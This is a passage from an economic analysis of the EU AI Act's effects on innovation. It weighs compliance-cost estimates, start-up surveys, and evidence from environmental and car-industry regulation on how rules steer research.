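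The optimistic result depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If they are only moderately good substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If the economy needs both together, only ending growth prevents disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the best policy combines the tax with the subsidy. The tax reduces today's pollution, and the subsidy redirects research. A tax high enough to do both would distort the economy too much.

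*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous) reports ample evidence for the basic mechanism in the energy sector, where innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. Applying the theory to AI is less straightforward. A carbon tax puts the same price on every tonne, while the AI Act's costs jump at legal boundaries that companies may be able to avoid. The Act also resembles a tax more than a subsidy, since it makes some uses more expensive without paying for research into better ones. Substitution is also easier for some uses than for others. An employer could quite easily replace one hiring program with a fairer one, but someone who wants fake nudes of a neighbour will not accept a harmless photo editor instead.

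Regulation can also change habits inside companies. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) describes how drug makers, who must prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, concentrate their research on compounds likely to pass the tests. Over time, development teams learn to look for risks early without thinking much about the law. Larouche and Yu conclude that such rules channel innovation rather than hamper it. This is plausible for the drug industry, which has patents and a steady supply of unmet medical needs, but a company with neither might do less research.

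### Can a rule pay for itself?

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that tough environmental standards could encourage companies to innovate. Meyers and de Streel distinguish three versions of the Porter hypothesis, which the two products can illustrate:

- In the narrow version, regulation changes the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing it. The company moves from A to B and earns 2 less, while society gains 12.
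- In the weak version, regulation triggers innovation that would not otherwise have happened. B does not exist until the rule gives the company a reason to invent it.
- In the strong version, regulation raises productivity by more than it costs. B turns out to earn 12, so the company ends up richer than it was with A.

One objection to the strong version of Porter's argument is that a company that could earn more would not need a law to make it do so. Porter answered that companies miss opportunities out of inertia, which outside pressure can overcome. Rules can also help when no company wants to move alone. Drivers hesitate to buy electric cars without charging stations, and companies hesitate to build charging stations without electric cars, so a common standard can start a market that both sides want. But Meyers and de Streel argue that if there is no market failure to correct, a rule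 just moves resources from productive work to compliance.

The steering argument depends only on the narrow version. Politicians who promise that the AI Act will also make Europe more competitive rely on something closer to the strong version, for which the evidence from environmental rules is more disputed. Very few studies have tested any version on digital rules.

### Certified safety and trust

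Vestager's claim that trust drives innovation has some support in economic theory. Suppose half of all tutoring programs are safe and worth €100 per pupil to a school, the other half are unsafe and worth €20, and the school cannot tell them apart. The school will then pay at most €60, the average value. If safe programs cost €70 to make, their makers leave the market, and schools that realise this will pay only €20 for the unsafe ones that remain. Economists call this a market for lemons. A reliable certificate that adds €10 to the cost would bring safe programs back, because schools would pay up to €100 for a program that costs €80 to make and certify.

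Larouche and Yu mention this as a reason why drug approval may encourage innovation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, make a similar case for the AI Act. (Two of the four authors work for companies in the Adevinta group.) They point to aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in the United States and Canada in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU in recent years. Safety rules very likely contributed, but engines, instruments and training also improved, and the figures do not show how much more people flew because of the rules.

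A certificate helps only if it is informative. Where providers assess themselves, buyers rely on the provider's honesty and on the authorities' later checks. Approval also does not guarantee customers. The US drug regulator approved the Alzheimer's medicine Aduhelm in 2021, but insurers hesitated to pay for it, few doctors prescribed it, and its maker abandoned it in 2024. Conversely, people use many products they distrust. Huq observes that Facebook and Google have not lost market share outside the United States despite years of scandals.

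Even where trust raises adoption, that trust is mainly about harm to the buyer. An employer may trust a hiring program that reliably saves money, however unfair it is to applicants. The trust argument is therefore weakest for externalities, which are the main reason to regulate.

### The Brussels effect

If companies apply EU rules everywhere, Europe can steer technology beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company will sell the European version of its product everywhere if meeting EU standards in its other markets costs less than maintaining a separate version for Europe. European firms may then benefit because they already know the rules, and a reputation for safety may help them more against cheaper competitors.

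Huq accepts that some global companies have extended European standards to all their users, and that Colorado's 2024 AI law followed the AI Act's approach. But he expects agreement on European rules to stay limited, for several reasons. Software can now detect a user's location, which makes separate versions of a product cheaper. In the example, the company will split its product if the cost of a second version falls from 4 to 1. EU rules spread most easily to countries with little power of their own. China's market is so large that a "Beijing Effect" might outweigh the European one. Rivalry between the United States and China will confine agreement to less important questions.

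The point about China is somewhat at odds with the one about separate versions, because if companies can easily adapt products to each country, Chinese standards should not spread far either. Huq doubts more broadly whether the EU gains anything when others copy its laws for free. Meyers and de Streel add that few countries have so far adopted anything like the AI Act, so it is more likely to put European companies at a disadvantage than to give them a head start.

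If no other country follows the EU's rules, the Act becomes less effective as industrial policy more than as protection, since most of its bans would still protect Europeans. The reach of EU rules matters more for general-purpose models, because a dangerous model developed elsewhere could still harm Europeans.

### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. Technical documentation takes roughly as long to write for a product with ten customers as for one with ten thousand. Suppose compliance costs €200,000 a year, and companies make a profit of 15% of revenue before that cost. A start-up with revenue of €1 million goes from a profit of €150,000 to a loss of €50,000. A company with revenue of €100 million sees its profit fall from €15 million to €14.8 million.

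The AI Act tries to reduce this problem by helping small firms. Eguiluz and colleagues list training, standard templates, a simpler quality management system for the very smallest firms, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI under official supervision. If these measures halved the start-up's cost, it would survive with a profit of €50,000. But it would still have lost two thirds of its profit, while the large company lost about 1%. A full exemption would solve the problem but leave people unprotected, since a small firm's grading software can be as unfair as a large one's. The GDPR can help show how much such costs have hurt small firms in practice.

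Large companies may even gain. If the start-up closes and its customers move to the large company, that company earns another €150,000 at the same profit margin. Two such closures would more than repay its €200,000. Established companies also have lobbyists and can influence the details of rules, while the firms most likely to overturn a market may be too young for anyone in government to have heard of them. Meyers and de Streel cite ChatGPT, which came from a company that few had considered a leader in technology.

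Rules can also favour established products without any lobbying. Larouche and Yu argue that approval systems are built around the way an industry already works. Drug regulation is designed for mass-produced medicines, so it is a poor fit for treatments that doctors adapt to each patient, and aviation rules written for crewed aircraft were hard to apply to drones. Such systems tend to encourage improvements to existing products over new products that would replace them.

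Large technology companies have complained about European rules, but those rules may still protect them, because a rule can reduce a large company's profits and hurt its rivals more. Regulation can also help new companies compete. Telecoms rules let them use the old monopolies' networks, and open banking gave financial start-ups access to customers' account data. Meyers and de Streel therefore suggest being especially sceptical of calls for deregulation that come mainly from large companies while smaller ones object.

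### Waiting for the rules

Uncertainty about future rules can delay even a profitable investment. Suppose a project costs 100, and a decision on how to regulate it is due next year. The project will be worth 150 if the rules are lenient and 70 if they are strict. Both outcomes are equally likely, so investing now brings an expected profit of 10, because the project is worth 110 on average. If the company waits for the decision, it can invest under lenient rules and avoid the loss under strict ones. That gives it an even chance of earning 50, or 25 on average, so it waits.

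Defenders can reply that passing a law ends the uncertainty, and in this example it does. Once the company knows the rules, it has nothing to gain by waiting. Europe would not be predictable without an AI law either, because courts and national governments would still have to decide what companies may do. But a law ends uncertainty only if its meaning is clear and its dates are firm. Draft guidelines and changing deadlines can keep companies waiting after the law passes. Larouche and Yu also describe a chilling effect, in which companies avoid things that are probably legal because they fear breaking an ambiguous law. Sandboxes can help, because a company can ask the regulator what the law requires before it sells anything.

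### Learning by trial and error

Developers often discover a product's uses and flaws only after people start using it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this with two competing versions of a technology. Either may be harmful, and only use can reveal it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one version is harmful. If half the economy uses it for a period without any sign of harm, Gans's formula lowers the estimate to about 18%. If nobody uses it, the estimate stays at 30%. Banning a version too early can therefore prevent people from finding out that the ban was unnecessary.

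Gans then considers how to respond once a harm is discovered. Banning research on the harmful version is worse than banning its use, because people can keep using it while nobody improves it. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use. Making companies pay for harm afterwards often does better still, because they then take into account harms that are possible but not yet proven. This is partly because a harmful technology may improve until its benefits exceed its harm. If further research doubled product A's earnings to 20 and the harm stayed at 15, society would have a net gain of 5.

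The model's results depend on the favourable assumptions that companies can abandon a harmful technology at no cost, that the harm has a price, and that victims can collect damages up to the full value of the product. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites scholars who instead prefer rules set in advance, because these can prevent harm rather than compensate for it and because some harms from AI stay hidden for a long time. Some errors are also too terrible to accept as a way of learning. Larouche and Yu discuss the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019. Investigators soon suspected a piece of flight-control software, in which Larouche and Yu see the influence of the software industry's habit of releasing products first and fixing them later.

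Slow approval can also cause deaths. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drug rules did so by keeping useful medicines from patients. Larouche and Yu respond that somebody always has to pay to find out whether a product is harmful, and that testing before sale mainly moves this cost earlier. They are right about the cost, but patients can still die while waiting for approval. Peltzman's objection applies less to the AI Act, which generally does not require a government licence before sale.

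Sandboxes allow some trial and error under supervision. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith face no fines under the Act, and the authorities can stop a test that goes wrong. But a small test may miss rare harms. In Gans's formula, if 1% of the economy uses the technology without trouble, the estimated chance of harm falls only from 30% to 29.8%. Close monitoring would probably reveal more than this calculation suggests, though not how a system behaves once millions of people depend on it.

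### Regulating uses that nobody has thought of

Lawmakers cannot list a technology's uses before its inventors discover them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people have reflexively demanded new laws for each new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, and concludes that the future needs protection from the law. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) argues that no regulation can foresee every product and risk, and that licensing would slow innovation drastically, but it still says government should give developers an incentive to avoid harm.

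Even a lawmaker who knew every use of a technology would need to know how risky each one was. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers can go faster by neglecting safety, at the risk of a disaster. If the risk is high enough, they choose safety anyway and regulation changes nothing. If it is low enough, the gain from speed outweighs the risk and regulation does harm. Regulation helps only between these levels, which means a 33% to 78% chance of disaster when neglecting safety makes development 1.5 times as fast. These figures are no guide to real policy, because the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. Including the public's would justify regulation at much lower risks. The model does show why the same rule can be right for one technology and wrong for another.

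Regulators who know little about a technology can make mistakes either by blocking good products or by allowing bad ones, so their ignorance is not a decisive argument for waiting. Larouche and Yu contrast a protective approach, which keeps a product off the market until someone shows it is safe, with a permissive one, which allows it until someone shows it is harmful. They consider neither suitable for AI. Regulators know too little to approve each system in advance, and a lot of damage can build up under the permissive approach, as it did with social networks.

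Larouche and Yu see the AI Act as a step towards a third approach, in which companies must consider risks while developing a product and keep discussing them with regulators. The Act defines AI broadly, so new techniques do not automatically escape it, and the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. But a harmful use that nobody foresaw may stay off the list for years. Larouche and Yu also concede that their approach needs companies to talk frankly and regulators to have enough expertise to understand them, but companies often have good commercial reasons not to be frank.

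### Does a harmful product count as innovation?

Part of the argument about whether regulation harms innovation is about what "innovation" means. People have traditionally measured it by novelty and economic growth. Larouche and Yu define it as an invention that spreads through society and has a positive impact in line with fundamental rights and public policy. Buyers and users decide whether an invention spreads, and the state judges whether its impact is good. Eguiluz and colleagues go further and treat innovation as synonymous with responsible innovation. By that definition, even a clever and popular AI system would not be an innovation if it systematically violated people's rights.

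On this definition, a rule that ends product A does not reduce innovation. The company still loses its 10, and customers lose something they were willing to pay for. Those losses may be well worth accepting, but they occur whether or not A is called innovation. The definition also does not help with product B, which does little harm and could count as innovation on either view. If the cost of complying ends B as well, society loses something good, and only evidence can show how often that happens.

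The definition is also hard to apply before people use a product, because nobody can be sure of its impact until then. Larouche and Yu acknowledge a large grey zone of inventions whose prospects are unclear. Regulation has most of its effect on research in this zone. The claim that "regulation does not harm innovation" also risks becoming true by definition, because anything a rule prevents can be dismissed as not real innovation.

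Counting every new product as a gain is also misleading. When the company in the example moves from A to B, its earnings fall from 10 to 8. A study that measured only earnings would show a 20% loss, even though the result for society improved from −5 to 7. Studies that count patents, start-ups or investment have the same problem unless they also record what the inventions do.

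## Cost forecasts and surveys of companies

The cost of complying with a rule partly determines whether it redirects companies or drives them out of a market. Most of the cost figures that politicians and lobbyists quote for the AI Act come from one study, which the Commission paid for while preparing its 2021 proposal. People have used it to support estimates as far apart as €100 million a year and €31 billion over five years.

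### The cost of one system

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, based their estimate on a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the work that five planned requirements would create, from checking data to holding meetings, and used standard tables from Germany's statistical office to estimate how long each task would take. The work came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Security tests, extra data and a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277 a year, about 17% of the development cost.

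The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) started from the same figures but arrived at only €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

| Requirement | Cost in the study | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Assigned to the user of the system |
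| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out as normal business practice |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 counted |

The Commission then deducted about a third of the remaining €10,780, again for things companies already do. Renda and colleagues made only one such deduction, of 36% by 2025, which left €18,629. The Commission also assigns the cost of oversight to somebody else, who still has to pay it. By its figures, a school that uses AI to grade exams would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on supervising it.

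Even €29,277 may be too low. When Renda and colleagues presented their estimates at a workshop, most experts said €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. If staff cost twice as much, the total rises to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost. The study also leaves out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, and the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. The Commission nevertheless called the method's result a theoretical maximum.

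A provider of a high-risk system also needs a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. For a company with 100 employees that didn't have one, Renda and colleagues estimated that setting it up and getting a first product certified would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. A company that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at the start. These figures came mostly from one health software specialist at Philips who knew the EU's rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 workshop participants who answered a short questionnaire thought they were the most realistic estimates. About a third of the initial cost is for outside audits and reviews, which the final Act does not require of most Annex III providers.

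The Commission left most of this cost out of its totals. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already have quality management in place. That is much less likely to be true of a new company than of a medical device maker, and Renda and colleagues warned that the initial cost could deter new entrants from developing high-risk AI.

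To extend the cost of one system to the whole economy, forecasters had to guess what share of systems would be high-risk. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%, and the Commission assumed 5% to 15%. Neither could count them, because lawmakers had not settled the list of high-risk systems. The Commission estimated a total cost of €100 million to €500 million for 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

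### How the same study produced €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much higher forecast by its analyst Benjamin Mueller. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that generally sides with industry.

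CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, responded in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suspected that Mueller had simply multiplied the 17% by all the AI investment expected in Europe, and the arithmetic supports this. In the higher of the study's two market forecasts, EU investment in AI grows from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, or €182 billion over the five years, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. The table shows how the total cost changes under other assumptions.

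| Assumptions | EU total, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems; companies do nothing already | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, minus what companies already do | €24.2 billion |
| 35% of systems, with the same deduction | €8.5 billion |
| 10% of systems, with the same deduction | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, same deduction, lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

The share of high-risk systems matters most. Mueller defended a high share to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, by arguing that the sectors the Act covers make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the Act classes only particular uses within those sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, these include systems that grade pupils or decide who gets a place, but not software that plans school bus routes. The true share is therefore probably well below 35%, though no data support 10% either. Even at 35%, the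 total is only about a quarter of Mueller's.

Mueller had a better reply to the deduction for normal practice. He asked why the Act was needed if companies already did what it requires. A Commission spokesperson answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. This is reasonable, because a law can bind careless companies while costing careful ones little. But to the extent that the Act is cheap because companies already comply, its defenders cannot claim that it changes what those companies build.

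The predicted fall in investment has weaker support. It seems to assume that if compliance adds about a fifth to the cost of AI, companies will invest about a fifth less. They might raise their prices and invest almost as much, or they might abandon some projects, which would cut investment in those projects by far more than a fifth. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) says the €31 billion excludes effects it considers impossible to quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

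All the totals assume that AI investment goes to systems costing €170,000 each. A single €17 million project therefore counts as 100 systems, each with its own paperwork, which probably overstates the compliance cost of large projects. Nobody can check the forecasts against what companies spent, because the high-risk duties did not apply in any of the five years.

### The €400,000 small business

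Mueller also warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. For a business with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, that would be 40% of annual profit. CEPS objected that Mueller had probably just added the €330,000 for a new quality management system to the €71,400 for maintaining it. But the original study also adds them, giving a maximum of €401,450 for the first year.

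Mueller wrongly applied a figure for a company with 100 employees to a business with no more than 50. For a company of 50, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000, or 22% to 32% of the same profit. That is still a heavy cost, though most of it would fall in the first year and later products would use the same system.

The number grew as other people repeated it. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", although €400,000 had been the maximum. The €31 billion figure still appeared in the headline of Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl's (2026) article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, almost four and a half years after CEPS had explained what was wrong with it.

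### Newer figures

Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group for technology companies, and wrote the article while lawmakers were negotiating the 2026 amendment. She puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure comes from the 2021 study and the upper one from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. The upper figure consists of €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 in operating costs. The operating costs are annual, so they do not belong in an initial cost. Bonefeld-Dahl then adds a further cost of up to €150,000 a year.

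DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that the Act costs companies €3.3 billion a year. This equals the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, assuming that 10% of systems are high-risk. The corresponding figure for the EU was €726 million. The match may be a coincidence, but a cost of €3.3 billion a year would be surprising before the high-risk duties apply.

In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised to cut administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029. That sum covers a package of digital laws, including changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules, but the German AI Association quoted it in a position paper on the AI amendment alone. For the AI Act itself, Eunews reported savings of at least €225 million a year from extending small firms' simplified requirements to somewhat larger companies. Both figures date from November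 2025, when the Commission proposed the changes, so they are forecasts for a draft that lawmakers later altered.

The €225 million is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier estimate. In 2021 it expected the high-risk requirements to cost all companies a combined €100 million to €500 million a year. One simplification for one group of companies would save about half of the upper figure, or more than twice the lower one. Growth in the AI market since then may explain part of the difference, but the Commission either underestimated the cost when it proposed the Act or overestimated the savings when it proposed to relax it.

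### What start-ups expected

While the law was still a draft, AI Austria and seven other European AI organisations surveyed 113 start-ups and seven venture capital funds. According to ActuIA, a French news site about AI, the start-ups gave these answers:

- 33% thought the draft would classify their system as high-risk, and another 15% were unsure;
- 51% expected the law to slow down their AI development;
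- about 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI;
- about 16% expected a positive effect on their business.

The organisers pointed out that 33% was far above the Commission's 5% to 15%. This was a fair warning that the official guess might be too low, but it does not show that a third of AI is high-risk. If the sample of 113 had been random, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 42%, and the sample was probably not random. ActuIA does not describe how the organisers recruited participants, but companies worried about the law had the most reason to take part.

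The start-ups also had to classify themselves under a complicated draft, and 35% of them had not known about it before the survey. Under the final Act, some could use the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission, by contrast, estimated a share of all AI applications, including the many routine tools that large companies build for their own use, so a third of start-ups could be in the high-risk tier even if only a tenth of all systems were.

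The survey answers about costs and competitiveness are less informative than they look. Half of the start-ups expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000. The upper end of that range is the 2021 study's maximum for setting up a quality management system, so many respondents may have been repeating that forecast rather than reporting their own calculation. Nearly three quarters of the investors expected the law to make European AI start-ups less competitive, but the sample was only seven funds, so that is about five of them.

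The way people are asked also affects their answers. When the Commission invited comments on its plans in 2020, 344 of the 408 position papers it received did not explicitly mention concerns about the cost of regulation. Those respondents could write about whatever mattered most to them, while the start-ups were asked specifically about the law's effects. But the plans were still vague, and companies may not have realised what they would involve.

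### What experts expected

The expert panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) gave a less alarming picture. The study used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Only 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, and 22 answered the first.

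One question was how likely the EU's approach was to hinder innovation and lead companies, investors and skilled workers to settle elsewhere. Ten of the 22 experts thought this unlikely, eight chose the middle of the scale, and four thought it likely. The question combines two predictions, so an expert who expected less innovation but no relocation had no good answer.

The panel had its own bias. Only two of the 22 experts worked in industry, while five worked for the Commission or Parliament. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that this may be why the group did not see regulation as a threat to innovation. The experts knew more about the law than most start-ups, but had less experience of launching a product. The study appeared in December 2025, but the experts answered in mid-2024, before any of the Act applied.

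Their views on enforcement may be more useful, since the subject was closer to their expertise. In the second round, 84% said it was important for the AI Office and national authorities to have enough resources for the Act to keep up with technology. Only 10% wanted the EU to keep relying on industry to regulate itself.

### Readiness and abandoned projects

More recent evidence about companies consists mainly of interviews and individual cases. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies working with high-risk systems struggled to get the information they needed to comply, particularly when they used open-source models. Companies using these models cannot simply ask a supplier for the missing documents, as they could if they had bought the model.

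Technical standards were another obstacle. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimated that a company needs six to 12 months to put a single standard into practice. European standards bodies were planning about 35 for the Act and expected to finish most of them by early 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start that August, but a company that received a standard in January 2026 might have needed until January 2027 to apply it. The postponement of those duties to December 2027 makes this less urgent, provided the standards arrive in time.

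Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, because animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at a factory at night and stopping production. The manufacturer abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require, including technical documentation, security tests and monitoring after the sale.

If the camera was safe, this was the kind of loss that critics of the Act worry about. But a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, so lawmakers had good reason to demand thorough testing. One of the burdens the company listed, a data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR and would have been required even without the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE says it knows of several such cases, but does not say how many projects its members completed under the same rules.

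### The entrepreneur who stayed away

The economist Luis Garicano, a former member of the European Parliament, tells a similar story in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. In 2025 an American entrepreneur in Palo Alto was building software that continuously adapts lessons to what each child does not yet understand. The entrepreneur told Garicano that the company would not enter the European market because the product would soon be illegal there.

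The AI Act would not ban the software as described. Garicano explains that it would be high-risk because it evaluates learning and directs lessons, but high-risk systems are legal if they meet the requirements. Adapting lessons is not high-risk in itself, as the tutoring example showed, and the ban on inferring pupils' emotions seems to cover only biometric data. Garicano also blames the GDPR's limits on data collection and automated decisions, which have applied since 2018 and would remain if the EU repealed the AI Act.

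The story does show that a law can keep a company away because of what people believe it requires, and European pupils lose the product even if they are wrong. The entrepreneur may have misunderstood the Act, but the Commission bears part of the blame because in 2025 it had not yet published even its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

The story cannot show how common such decisions are, or whether this company would have come to Europe without the Act. Selling to schools in many countries and languages is difficult anyway, and American start-ups often begin with their large home market. The entrepreneur also gave up nothing by saying this. Closing a European office or turning down a signed contract would have been much stronger evidence.

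### Who gains from which number

Companies and their associations benefit when lawmakers believe that compliance is expensive, because they may win an exemption or a delay. A start-up that says in a survey that it might leave Europe is not committed to leaving. Officials benefit from low cost estimates when they want to pass a law, and from high estimates of savings when they want to simplify one. The Commission wanted to pass the Act in 2021 and to simplify it in 2025, and its figures changed accordingly. Not every official defends the Act. Gabriele Mazzini, its principal drafter at the Commission, said in 2025 that he had come to doubt whether AI technology should be regulated at all.

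People with an interest in a cost estimate can still be right about it, so checking the arithmetic was more useful in both cases than asking who had paid for the work. Mueller worked for an industry-friendly think tank, but he was right that the 2021 study contained a figure of about €400,000. The study's researchers were right about the €31 billion, although they were defending their own work.

Neither side has measured what the public would gain. The European Commission cites an estimate that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, but this estimate compares them with separate national rules and does not measure the value of fairer or safer systems. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that studies of compliance costs also leave out how much of the cost companies pass on to consumers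 and how regulation affects trust. Its own model shows that greater consumer trust could offset much of the cost, but it found little information on whether trust would increase. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which supports regulation but fears its cost for small firms, asks in *The AI Act* for a European study of the benefits and actual effects.

Such a study would also have to consider how many people each system reaches. Complying with the five requirements would cost €29,277 a year, which is about €3 per pupil for a grading program with 10,000 pupils and about €293 per pupil for one with 100. Many parents would probably pay €3 for better-tested grading, but few would pay €293.

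## What environmental and telecoms rules did to innovation

Carmakers, power companies and phone makers have worked under strict rules for decades, so researchers can check what they went on to invent, whereas forecasts and surveys only record what people expect a rule to do. Most of this research relies on patent counts. These are a rough measure, since companies keep some inventions secret and many patents are worth little. But patents describe what an invention is for, which makes them useful for studying whether regulation steers technology.

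### Fuel prices and car patents

Philippe Aghion, who helped develop the model of clean and dirty research described earlier, tested its main prediction on the car industry in a 2016 study with other colleagues. They followed 3,412 firms from 1986 to 2005. To screen out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all of Europe, the United States and Japan. Clean patents covered electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones covered the internal combustion engine. Firms that depend on different national markets face different fuel prices, so the researchers could compare how each firm's patenting changed as the price it faced rose or fell.

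Firms filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones when the fuel price, including tax, was 10% higher. The true figure for clean patents could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%. One alternative method gave a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance, though Aghion and his colleagues thought that method unsuitable for an industry in which past patents influence later ones.

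A higher fuel price shifts patenting from dirty to clean technology with almost no change in the total. By 2005 the industry was filing about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. At that ratio, a 10% rise in the fuel price would increase the clean patents to about 66 and reduce the dirty ones to about 94. The total would stay at about 160, but the clean share would rise from 37.5% to about 41%.

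The study also found that research builds on itself, as the model predicts. Firms with a long record of engine patents tended to file more of them, and firms surrounded by other companies' clean research did more clean research. A price change therefore has to work against research patterns that grow stronger each year.

Not all of this effect was due to policy, because fuel prices depend on the price of oil, which governments mostly do not set, as well as on taxes. The study also included one measure of conventional regulation, an index of how strictly each country limited pollutants from car exhausts, and found no clear effect on clean or dirty patents. But the estimate was so imprecise that making the limits one step stricter, on a scale from 0 to 5, could have meant anything from a quarter fewer clean patents to a third more. The limits also covered pollutants that carmakers can reduce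 by cleaning up petrol engines, so they gave carmakers little reason to invent electric cars.

### Do rules work as well as prices?

The AI Act sets requirements and does not charge anyone for each unit of harm, so its closest comparison in the car industry is a limit on emissions rather than a tax on fuel. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025) compares the two using patents from 2000 to 2016. It separates fuel taxes from the price of the fuel itself, and includes standards that limit the average carbon dioxide emissions or fuel use of a manufacturer's new cars.

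Two earlier studies found that such standards had no effect on green patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think those studies measured the standards badly, because they looked only at the level of the limit. For most of the years studied, the average manufacturer already met the limit and didn't have to improve. Governments also announce limits years before enforcing them, and manufacturers adjust their research after the announcement. Rozendaal and Vollebergh therefore measured how much the average manufacturer still had to improve each year to meet the limit by the deadline.

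Suppose new cars emit 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average, and the government announces a limit of 130 grams that takes effect in five years. The required improvement is 30 grams in five years, or 6 grams a year. If the government allows eight years instead, the required improvement falls to 3.75 grams a year. If the average car already emits 125 grams, no improvement is required.

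Measured this way, standards strongly and consistently increased patents for electric cars and hydrogen fuel cells. Taxes also encouraged clean patents, but less reliably. Neither policy reduced dirty patents, although a higher fuel price before tax did. Standards therefore seem to have made the overall mix of research cleaner by adding clean research, while companies went on improving the combustion engine.

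Manufacturers had cheaper ways to comply than inventing something. They could lower the prices of their small cars to sell more of them, build cars with less horsepower, or install existing fuel-saving parts. Only a demanding standard makes research into a radically different car worth the expense. Some manufacturers also got around the rules. Japanese firms made their cars heavier where the rules let heavier cars emit more, and European firms made cars that performed better in the test laboratory than on the road.

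Customer pressure can also steer innovation. In a later study of 8,562 firms in the car sector, Aghion and other co-authors found that firms more exposed to pro-environmental public attitudes were more likely to direct their innovation toward clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Realistic increases in both competition and pro-environmental attitudes could have as much effect as a major rise in fuel prices. Customer pressure would help with AI products whose buyers care about the harm, but less with hiring software, where the harm falls on applicants.

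### What the carbon market changed

The EU Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of permits and lets companies trade them, which puts a price on emissions and allows a company that cuts its emissions to sell the permits it no longer needs. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared regulated firms with similar unregulated ones to find out whether the system led companies to invent cleaner technology.

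Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated group over the same period. Subtracting one change from the other removes differences that already existed between the groups. It also removes the effects of other events, such as the steep rise in the oil price, that a comparison of regulated firms before and after 2005 would attribute to the carbon market. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand and try to make them as alike as possible.

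In its simplest form the calculation takes four numbers.

| Low-carbon patents | 2000–2004 | 2005–2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | 972 | 2,189 | +125% |
| All other firms | 12,037 | 19,841 | +65% |

If the regulated firms' patents had also grown by 65%, they would have filed about 1,604 in the second period, 585 fewer than they did. Calel and Dechezleprêtre call this estimate naive because the two groups were already different before the market existed. About one firm in 5,500 was regulated, yet those firms had filed roughly one in twelve of the earlier low-carbon patents. A change in the oil price or in government research funding could easily have affected the two groups differently.

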